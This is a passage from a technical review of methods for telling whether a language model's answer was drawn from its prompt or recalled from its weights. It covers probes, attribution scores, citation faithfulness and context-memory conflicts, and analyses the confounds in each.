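The simplest classifier is a linear probe on the last layer. The layer-weighted probe instead learns how much to use each layer. It has one adjustable number *t* per layer, which it converts into positive weights *a* that add up to 1. With *h*ₗ for the activations in layer *l*,

*a*ₗ = exp(*t*ₗ) / Σₖ exp(*t*ₖ)

*h*(blend) = Σₗ *a*ₗ*h*ₗ

*p* = σ(*w* · *h*(blend) + *b*)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *t*, *w* and *b* together. The third classifier also combines the layers, but passes the result through a small neural network.

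The table gives macro-F1 on about 5,000 test examples per model. No article contributed examples to both the training set and the test set.

| Model | Position | Last layer | Layer-weighted | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | First generated token | 0.841 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Mistral 7B | First generated token | 0.844 | 0.922 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | First generated token | 0.835 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
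| Llama 3.1 8B | Last token of the name | 0.854 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Mistral 7B | Last token of the name | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Last token of the name | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

Blending the layers adds 5 to 9 points, and the neural network adds at most 1.4 more. The layer-weighted probe relies mostly on the language model's middle and upper-middle layers. It learns the layer weights in training, so the researchers avoid the inflated scores that come from picking the best layer afterwards.

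Brink and colleagues then used the layer-weighted probe, without retraining it, on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. Each SQuAD question comes with a passage containing the answer, and the researchers dropped questions the model could answer without the passage. WebQuestions has no passages. The probe labeled 94.3% to 99.7% of the SQuAD answers "prompt" and 96.7% to 99.9% of the WebQuestions answers "memory".

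Each collection has only one label, however, so a program that outputs "prompt" whenever there is a passage would score 100% on both. The probe can't have learned that rule from AttriWiki, where every prompt includes a passage, but it could have learned to output "prompt" whenever the passage contains the answer, which would also score almost 100%.

### A known name missing, an unknown name present

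AttriWiki uses only two of the four combinations of knowledge and text:

| | Name left in the passage | Name removed from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall it | Not used: both sources have it | "Memory" |
| Model can't recall it | "Prompt" | Not used: neither source has it |

Brink and colleagues use each question in only one version, so whether the model can recall the answer and whether the passage contains it both change with the label. They nevertheless describe the prompts as pairs that differ only in whether the entity is present.

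The more obvious confound is whether the passage contains the answer string. As with Kahardipraja and colleagues' probe, a program that only searched the passage for the answer could get nearly all the labels right. A probe could do something similar, since induction heads respond when text repeats. The layer-weighted probe scores 2 to 4 points higher at the last token of a name, when the model has processed the full name, than at the first generated token. This fits a probe that detects whether the name repeats text from the passage, although the full name also gives the probe more information about how familiar the name is.

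A model may attend to an answer in the passage without using it. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) examined an attention head whose attention helps locate the part of a passage that an answer came from. When the model answered from memory, this head still attended strongly to the different answer planted in the passage. A detector based on such a head could therefore label an answer "prompt" when it came from the weights.

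Familiarity is the other confound. Ferrando and colleagues showed that models have strong internal signals for names they know. But Brzezinka found that models recognise entities long before they have reliable facts about them, so AttriWiki's "prompt" class should include some names that the model recognises but couldn't produce from a description. Scoring the probe on these names alone would show how much it relies on familiarity.

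### What the controls exclude

The classifiers trained only on the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.68, well below the probes. But they did not receive the model's answer, so they could not check whether the passage contained it.

A stronger text classifier might also have done better. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) studied a related problem, detecting when an AI agent makes up a detail the user never gave, such as a flight date. A language model trained to judge the text alone reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.915. A linear probe on the agent's activations reached 0.782, even though the probe's test set left out one kind of error. An adapter trained to work inside the agent's model did best, at 0.966.

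Brink and colleagues ran three further tests with questions from SQuAD. In one, they paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe output "memory" for 92% of the answers. This confirms that the probe doesn't output "prompt" just because there is a passage. It doesn't rule out that the probe relies on the model's familiarity with the answer or on whether the answer appears in the passage. The model knows these answers and the passages don't contain them, so either cue would lead to "memory".

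Another test used passages that contained the correct answer word for word in an unrelated context. The layer-weighted probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.724, and the neural network's fell to 0.541. Brink and colleagues conclude that the neural network had learned to rely on repeated names and that the linear probe was more robust.

If every answer in this test is labelled "memory", the linear probe output "prompt" for 27.6% of them. A program that searched for the answer string would get 0% right, not 50%, so even the neural network wasn't relying on the string alone. Some of the "prompt" outputs may have been correct, because a model can copy a name from a sentence that doesn't support it, as ATLAS did with Milan.

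The remaining test used questions that the model could answer from memory, with passages that also supported the answer. The probe output "prompt" for 87.1% of them. Brink and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models mostly use the passage when they have both sources. But these answers have no true source label, so the test can't measure the probe's accuracy. The probe isn't simply detecting whether the model has stored the fact, because then it would have output "memory".

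The table compares the probe with two hypothetical detectors. One outputs "memory" whenever the model knows the answer, and the other outputs "prompt" whenever the passage contains it. For the row with an unrelated passage, I assume that the model knew the answers and that all of them were labeled "memory".

| Test | Knowledge detector | String detector | Layer-weighted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer, irrelevant passage | memory | memory | 92% memory |
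| Known answer, in an unrelated passage | memory | prompt | 72.4% memory |
| Known answer, in a supporting passage | memory | prompt | 87.1% prompt |

The last two rows are the most informative because each imaginary detector gives the same output in both, yet the probe switches from mostly "memory" to mostly "prompt". A simple combination of the two cues wouldn't explain that change. The probe seems to respond to whether the passage supports the answer.

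That could be because the model copies more from passages that support the answer. But the probe could also be detecting the support itself, whether or not the model uses it. Afendulev and colleagues left open the same possibility for models' own reports about their sources.

### Training without conflicts and testing with them

Brink and colleagues also tested their AttriWiki probe on prompts that contradict the model. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the method of Tighidet and colleagues, which is trained on such prompts. The AttriWiki probe can't have learned from its training examples which side wins a conflict, so these scores are good evidence that it detects more than how the model resolves conflicts.

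In a prompt such as "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by", only the planted answer appears in the text, so a detector that checks only whether the answer appears in the prompt would score almost 100%. A detector that checks only whether the answer is a familiar name would score near chance, because "Toyota" and "Microsoft" are both well known. The probe's score is between the two, so neither confound alone accounts for it.

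Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, tested transfer in the other direction. The probe was trained on substituted passages and their unaltered versions, so it detects conflict rather than source. Qwen2.5 7B was then told to split deliberately vague biographies into single claims and replace vague phrases with details from its weights. Of the claims, 308 restated the biography and 157 added a recalled detail missing from it. The biographies did not contradict these details, so the two groups differed in source without any conflict.

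The conflict-trained probe separated the groups with an area under the curve of at most 0.70, while a probe trained on the claims themselves reached 0.93 to 0.96. The higher scores don't prove that the second probe detected the source, because presence in the text is a confound here too. Only the restated claims have their content in the biography.

Yen also used biographies with a changed year and compared claims that copied the false year with claims that restored the true one. The conflict-trained probe scored 0.98 in the last layer but only 0.53 in layer 22. To see how unusual 0.98 was, Yen replaced the probe with random directions in the same layer, most of which scored between 0.09 and 0.91. After correction for the number of layers tested, the probe beat random directions only in the last layer, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. A high score on a small set of similar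 examples can therefore be very weak evidence unless it is compared with scores from random directions.

The way researchers split their data can also distort results. When Yen put the altered and unaltered versions of the same passage on opposite sides of the split, accuracy in layer 8 was 24.4%, far below guessing, because the probe was trained on one version and tested on a near copy with the opposite label. Keeping the versions together gave 56%. AttriWiki prevents this kind of error by keeping all examples from an article on the same side of the split.

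The two studies suggest that training without conflicts transfers to conflicts better than training on conflicts transfers to cases without them. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different tasks and measures. Yen also trained the probe at the end of the prompt but applied it at the end of each claim, which could have lowered its score.

### Labelling by what the model trained on

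Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, avoid conflicts in another way. They give a model a Wikipedia passage to continue and label the example by whether the passage was in the training data. For each layer, they compare the activations with the passage, *h*(with), to those without it, *h*(without), along a chosen direction *v*:

shift = (*h*(with) − *h*(without)) · *v*

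A classifier that combined these shifts with measures of the output separated the two groups with an area under the curve of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. Every example includes a passage, so the presence of text is not a confound, whereas it would be in a comparison of SQuAD with WebQuestions.

But the label doesn't identify the source of an answer. The researchers acknowledge that a passage in the training data makes recall possible without showing that the model relied on recall. The model may not have retained the passage, or may have retained it and still taken the answer from the prompt.

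The passages' dates also raise doubts. The "trained on" passages come from Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024, so they probably trained on many of the later passages as well. The classifier might then be detecting the age of the subject or how often the model had encountered it. Matching passages by topic changed the results by at most 0.06, but this control doesn't match them by date.

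### When the wrong source goes with the wrong answer

Brink and colleagues checked whether models made more mistakes when the probe pointed to the wrong source. They used known facts with irrelevant passages, where the model should answer from memory, and unknown facts with relevant passages, where it should use the prompt. Their measure was the relative risk:

relative risk = error rate when the probe indicates the wrong source / error rate when it indicates the right source

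The model made up to about 70% more errors when the probe's output was "prompt" but the model should have used memory, and about 30% more when the output was "memory" but it should have used the passage. The associations were highly significant, but many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the right source.

These increases are surprisingly small if the probe is accurate. An answer copied from an irrelevant passage should nearly always be wrong. If all the answers the probe assigned to such passages were wrong, a relative risk of 1.7 would mean that about 59% of the answers it assigned to memory were wrong too, although the model had answered these questions correctly without the passage. Similarly, an answer from memory should usually be wrong when the model doesn't know the fact. If all the answers the probe assigned to memory in these cases were wrong, a relative risk of 1.3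 would mean that about 77% of the answers it assigned to the relevant passage were wrong too, even though the passage contained the right answer.

The error rates are probably this high because the probe assigned many correct answers to the wrong source. Irrelevant text can interfere with recall, and the scoring was strict enough to reject "smaller" when the expected answer was "smaller houses", but these effects seem unlikely to produce so many errors.

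The association doesn't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, either. A model might take a name from the passage because it has already failed to recall the fact. Difficult questions could also make the model uncertain, which could both lead to mistakes and affect the probe's output.

To test the cause, researchers would have to change which source the model uses while keeping the question and passage the same, then check whether the answer improves. The steering method of Farahani and colleagues could do this. They found that a small intervention makes a model copy from its prompt with little damage to fluency, but that recall is harder to induce. The larger errors in AttriWiki's analysis occur when the model should have used its memory, so correcting them would require inducing recall. Researchers would also have to apply the intervention to answers that were already right,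 to find out how many errors it causes.

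## Answers that the prompt and the memory both support

Brink and colleagues' probe classified 87.1% of the answers that both the passage and the model's memory supported as "prompt", but the available labelling methods can't check whether those classifications are right. Labelling by match and labelling by availability give these answers no label, and labelling by intervention gives "memory" whichever source the model used, as with the true passage about the Eiffel Tower.

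Such answers are common. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, gave five models questions from six collections in which every passage contains the right answer. They asked each question without the passage first and discarded those the model got right, since these involved no conflict. The discarded questions are the ones with two sufficient sources:

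| Collection | Questions | Llama 2 7B right without the passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo right without the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12,836 | 44% | 66% |
| SQuAD | 10,507 | 31% | 40% |
| NewsQA | 4,212 | 16% | 17% |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 66% | 89% |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | 73% | 90% |
| HotpotQA | 5,901 | 28% | 43% |
| All six | 58,221 | 49% | 65% |

Some of these answers were probably guesses, and a company's internal documents would contain fewer facts that a model already knows. For public facts, though, the share is probably higher with today's models.

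### Three models that all answer "Berlin"

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the example of a passage that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. Imagine three models that all give this answer but work differently:

| Model | Source of "Berlin" with the true passage | Answer with the passage deleted | Answer if the passage names Bonn |
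|---|---|---|---|
| Copies whenever the passage offers an answer | prompt | Berlin | Bonn |
| Always recalls | memory | Berlin | Berlin |
| Recalls, but gives way if the passage disagrees | memory | Berlin | Bonn |

Removing the passage would not change any of the three answers, so a removal test labels them all "memory", which is incorrect for the first.

Changing the passage to say Bonn identifies the model that always answers from memory, but it can't distinguish the other two. The third model answered from memory when the passage was true and from the prompt when the passage was false. A label from the Bonn test therefore doesn't apply to the original answer, even though the question and the rest of the passage are the same.

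### Blocking a route while the text stays in place

Researchers can also leave the passage in the prompt and block the attention heads that carry information from it to the answer. This avoids side effects of deleting text, such as a shorter prompt. But the model may then recall the answer from its weights, just as it can when the passage is deleted.

Suppose copying and recall each add something to the score of "Berlin", and the next-best city has a score of 3. Researchers could record what each route contributes in the normal run, then hold one route at that recorded value while they block the other. The sums below show copying first and recall second:

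| What happens in the normal run | Normal run | Copying blocked, recall free to respond | Copying blocked, recall held | Recall blocked, copying held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes are active | 6 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 5, Berlin | 6 + 0, Berlin |
| Copying is active, recall is in reserve | 6 + 0, Berlin | 0 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 0, another city | 6 + 0, Berlin |
| Only recall is active | 0 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 5, Berlin | 0 + 0, another city |

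Blocking copying alone gives "Berlin" in every row. The last two columns together distinguish the three cases, because a route that is held fixed can't compensate for a blocked one.

Blocking one route at a time works only if researchers know which parts of the network belong to each route. Li, Chen and Tong found that the most influential attention heads contribute to both prompt knowledge and memorized knowledge, which would make the routes hard to block separately. If both routes are active, neither "prompt" nor "memory" is a correct label by itself. A number for each route's contribution, such as 6 and 5, would describe the answer better.

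### Scoring a passage sentence by sentence

Some methods measure how much a model relies on a passage without using constructed source labels. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, ARC-JSD, to find the sentence that an answer depends on most. The model first answers with the full passage. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time from the passage and record the probability of each possible next token at every position in the same answer.

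They compare the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With *M* for the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL for a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

This is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they don't overlap at all. The score of a sentence *c* is the sum over the tokens *r*ⱼ of the answer:

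score(*c*) = Σⱼ JSD( *P*(*r*ⱼ with the full passage), *P*(*r*ⱼ without *c*) )

Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the passage. If the capital isn't stored in the weights, deleting the sentence might lower this to 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.82 bits when all other words count as one outcome. If it is stored there, the probability might fall only to 0.97, which gives a score of about 0.004 bits.

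Li and colleagues suggest flagging an answer if no sentence reaches 0.02 bits, because they take such low scores as a sign that the model answered from memory or that the passage was irrelevant. But this would also flag the answer from the first of the three imaginary models, which copied "Berlin" from the passage. An answer that doesn't draw on memory at all can also be flagged if two sentences state the same fact, because deleting either one leaves the other.

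The researchers tested the method on three question sets in which the sentence containing the evidence is marked. Across four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, its top-ranked sentence matched the marked one about 10.7% more often than other methods' choices did. This is good evidence that the method can find the relevant sentence, but a match doesn't establish that the model took its answer from there. A model that recalled "Berlin" might still become slightly more confident because of the right sentence, which would then rank first with a tiny score.

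To find the parts of the network involved, the researchers deleted the top-ranked sentence and used the logit lens to apply the same measure to each attention head and feed-forward layer. The most affected heads were mainly in the higher layers, and the most affected feed-forward layers were the middle and higher ones. So feed-forward layers, which researchers often associate with memory, also respond to the passage's content, as Farahani and Johansson found in ATLAS.

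As a check, the researchers left the text in place and disabled the ten highest-scoring heads. This changed the models' predictions by 2.23 on their scale, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random results had a standard deviation of 0.76, so the difference is less clear than it looks. The researchers also compared their ranking with one based on how much each layer moves the prediction towards the answer. The reported rank correlations run from 6.65 to 8.06, presumably multiplied by ten because a correlation can't exceed 1. Some agreement is inevitable because the comparison also uses a consensus ranking built from both measures.

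### A score for memory and a score for the passage

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, score the two sources separately. Their parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the word that the model is about to predict. They apply the logit lens to the model's vector just before and just after the layer, and calculate

parametric knowledge score = JSD( *q*(before), *q*(after) )

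where *q* is the resulting distribution over words. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

The researchers compute the external context score for each attention head. For each answer token, they average the final-layer vectors of the 10% of passage tokens to which the head attends most. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own final-layer vector, so it is high when the answer resembles the text the head attended to.

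Both scores can be misleading when the answer is "Berlin". A recalled "Berlin" resembles the "Berlin" in the passage, so the external context score could be high even if the model copied nothing. A feed-forward layer can also change the prediction by processing a name that attention has just brought in from the passage, which would raise the parametric knowledge score for a copied answer. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as proxies that may not be exact.

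They validated the scores on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked hallucinations, which are statements that an accurate passage contradicts or doesn't support. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher external context score on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Feed-forward scores in the later layers were higher on the hallucinated responses. A detector that combines the two scores reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.73 to 0.82 on RAGTruth, depending on the model and version.

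A hallucination label doesn't identify where an answer came from. If the passage supports "Berlin", the answer counts as truthful whether the model copied or recalled it. A hallucinated detail doesn't have to come from a stored fact either, since the model may have made it up.

Sun and colleagues also altered the model's internal computations while leaving the passage in the prompt. They replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the contributions of five feed-forward layers by ten. Each change reduced the probability of truthful responses more than the same change to nearby heads or layers did, which shows that the selected heads and layers affect truthful responses. But the researchers didn't separately analyze the responses that the model could have produced without the passage. For those responses, recall might have compensated for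 the damaged heads.

They did examine such responses in another experiment, where they asked the model the questions without the documents and had GPT-4o judge the replies. On the questions it could answer this way, the copying heads had higher external context scores, and the feed-forward layers lower parametric knowledge scores, than on hallucinated responses. This comparison also sets truthful responses against false ones, which differed in the same direction in the main experiment, so it is weak evidence that a model relies on the passage even when it knows the answer. Comparing truthful answers the model knew with truthful answers it didn't know would be much more informative.

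Later detectors use the same two scores, also to detect hallucinations. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies across a model's possible answers. *InterpDetect* (2025) calculates the scores for longer spans of text, partly because scoring every token takes a lot of computation.

### The same score when there is only one source

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions without any passage, then used a classifier to predict whether each answer was correct, based on the parametric knowledge scores from all layers. The classifier's area under the curve was 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but 0.54 to 0.56, barely above chance, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

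Every answer in this experiment came from the weights, if we count guesses. The score still varied enough on TriviaQA to help separate right answers from wrong ones, so it must depend on something besides whether the model used its prompt or its memory. Liu and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers behave differently depending on how familiar a question is. If so, familiarity would confound this score too.

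In a second experiment, the researchers gave four models three kinds of passage: a correct one, the same passage with the answer replaced, and an irrelevant one. They subtracted a rescaled parametric knowledge score from the external context score. The difference was higher for the correct passage than for the altered one in 79.2% of cases on average, and higher than for the irrelevant one in 84.3%. Guessing would give 50%.

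These labels describe the quality of the passage. A model can copy from a correct passage or an altered one, so a score that measured only copying wouldn't necessarily be higher for correct passages. The models answered 44% to 71% of the questions correctly with no passage, so many of the correct passages also agreed with what the models knew. This agreement may raise the score even if the model copies no more. Researchers could test this by comparing the scores for correct passages on questions the model can answer alone with the scores on questions it can't.

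### Supported by the passage, or taken from it?

Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, studied longer answers to prompts without deliberate conflicts. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into single facts and gave nine models up to 50 facts about a subject, followed by a request such as "With this information, tell me about Boeing 717." They also split each response into single facts, and a program counted each fact as contextual if the prompt supported it and as parametric if it didn't.

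With 50 facts in the prompt, responses were on average 67% contextual and 33% parametric. Eight of the models were between 66% and 72% contextual, while the small model Phi-3 was at 49%. When told to use only the information provided, the models added very little to it.

The models must have recalled, inferred or made up the 33% of facts that were not in the prompt. In one response about the Boeing 717, for example, GPT-4o added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. The 67% that were in the prompt are much harder to interpret, because a fact that a model recalled also counts as contextual if it is in the prompt. The researchers used Wikipedia because it is a common source of training text, so the models probably knew much of the content already. For the five subjects that the researchers checked, responses written without any facts in the prompt were similar to the facts in the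 longest prompts. The share of facts that the models actually took from the prompt could therefore be well below 67%.

GPT-4o's responses mostly followed the order of the facts in the prompt, and the first quarter of the prompt most closely resembled the first quarter of the response. This order could have come from the prompt or from the model's weights, because the facts were in Wikipedia's order, which the model may also have learned. Tao and colleagues suggest shuffling the facts in future work. If the response followed the shuffled order, at least its organisation would have to come from the prompt.

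Aliases, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", could help show where a short answer came from. If a model answers "Saint Peter" without a passage in its prompt and "Simon Peter" with one that uses that name, it took the wording from the passage, even though its memory supports the same answer. It might still have recalled the person from memory and then used the passage's name for him, so the alias is stronger evidence that the passage influenced the answer than that memory played no part.

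### Citations added to a known answer

A citation alone doesn't show that an answer came from the cited document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. The causal condition is difficult to test when the model may also remember the answer, as with "Berlin". They require that altering the relevant information change either the statement or the process that produced it, and the new process may use the model's memory. If the model falls back on memory, it still answers "Berlin", so researchers would have to look inside the model to see that the process changed.

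Their experiment tests whether citations follow matching words. They had Command R+, a model trained to answer from documents, answer questions with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a document for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. When they asked again, the same phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the answers. Among those answers, the model cited the altered document for the phrase in these shares of cases:

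| Document that received the phrase | Share cited |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model considered relevant but had not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The researchers conclude that the model often post-rationalizes, meaning that it produces an answer first and then looks for a document to cite. Command R+ writes an answer without citations before it writes one with them, which partly supports this conclusion. But the answer could have come from a document. The model might have copied "Emperor penguin" from the original source and then cited every document containing those words. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a citation doesn't reliably show where an answer came from, but weak evidence that the answers came from memory.

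The paper's abstract also states that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. That figure is how often the model cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so the rate of unfaithful citations for ordinary documents could be quite different.

### Real documents and artificial conflicts

After discarding the questions the models could already answer, Kortukov and colleagues tested how often real documents corrected the models' mistakes. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had malaria in 1873, but the document gave the disease as cholera. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral repeated their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. Kortukov and colleagues contrast these rates with up to 20% on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA in Longpre and colleagues' work.

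The studies differ in more than whether the text was real or artificial. Longpre and colleagues used older models and replaced true answers with false ones, while here the documents were true and the remembered answers false. A document may override a model's mistakes more easily than facts the model has seen many times. Scoring also affects the results. With exact matching of answers and no filtering, Llama 2 7B appeared to keep 2.1% to 9.2% of its answers, instead of 0.4% to 3.4%.

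Real documents can also contain the model's remembered answer while supporting a different one, which substitution rules out. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" from memory when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, but the document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. If the model still answers "Beyoncé" with the document in its prompt, labelling by match assigns the answer to memory, even though the name is also in the prompt. When Llama 2 7B kept its remembered answer despite a conflict, that answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of cases, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% of all conflicts.

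Editing the text confirmed that the name's presence there affected the model's answers. When the researchers masked the name, the share of answers that Llama 2 7B kept on SearchQA fell from 2.2% to 0.7%. When they added the remembered answer after the words "Unrelated text", the share on SQuAD rose from 0.4% to 12.0%. Some of these answers therefore depended on both the weights and the prompt, since the model favoured a name it remembered but often gave it only when it appeared in the text.

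Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 pairs, each containing a claim from a fact-checking site and a piece of evidence retrieved from the web. About half of the evidence was insufficient or took no clear position, and the artificial datasets leave out such evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's own judgement conflicted with 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact. Even 58% hardly fits the paper's description of conflicts as rare in retrieved data.

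To measure how much the evidence affected a model, Hagström and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True", "False" and "None" with and without it. For each word, with *p* for the probability without the evidence and *p′* for the probability with it, they calculated

change = (*p′* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) if the probability rose, or (*p′* − *p*) / *p* if it fell

They then averaged the three changes, reversing the sign for words that should become less likely. Dividing each change by the largest change possible helps with claims the model already rates as likely to be true, because a small shift near certainty can count as much as a large one elsewhere. If supporting evidence raises "True" from 0.98 to 0.99 and halves the other two probabilities, the score is 0.5, the same as when "True" rises from 0.10 to 0.55 and the others halve. This makes the measure more sensitive to two-source cases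 but also to noise. If the model uses the evidence but its confidence doesn't increase, the score is zero.

On the artificial datasets, refuting evidence often moved the models' judgements in the wrong direction. This rarely happened on DRUID, where supporting evidence also had less effect. Properties such as the evidence's length or its similarity to the claim predicted little on their own. Hagström and colleagues therefore doubt that attention heads found with artificial conflicts play the same roles with real documents. They found that the mechanism and the effects of intervening on it stayed the same when CounterFact's unfinished sentences were turned into claims to verify, so the task format may matter less than the text. *Memory vs. Context?* also warns that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model, because heads can switch roles.

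Constructed tests can still establish that a particular head copies text, and a head that copies an invented name may well copy "Berlin" too. The cut-off between "prompt" and "memory" is less likely to carry over to true passages. A detector trained on invented facts or contradictions is fitted to the strength of copying when the model has nothing to recall or recalls a different answer. With a true passage, recall supports the same answer, so weaker copying might be enough to produce it, and the detector could output "memory" even though the model partly copied the answer from the prompt.
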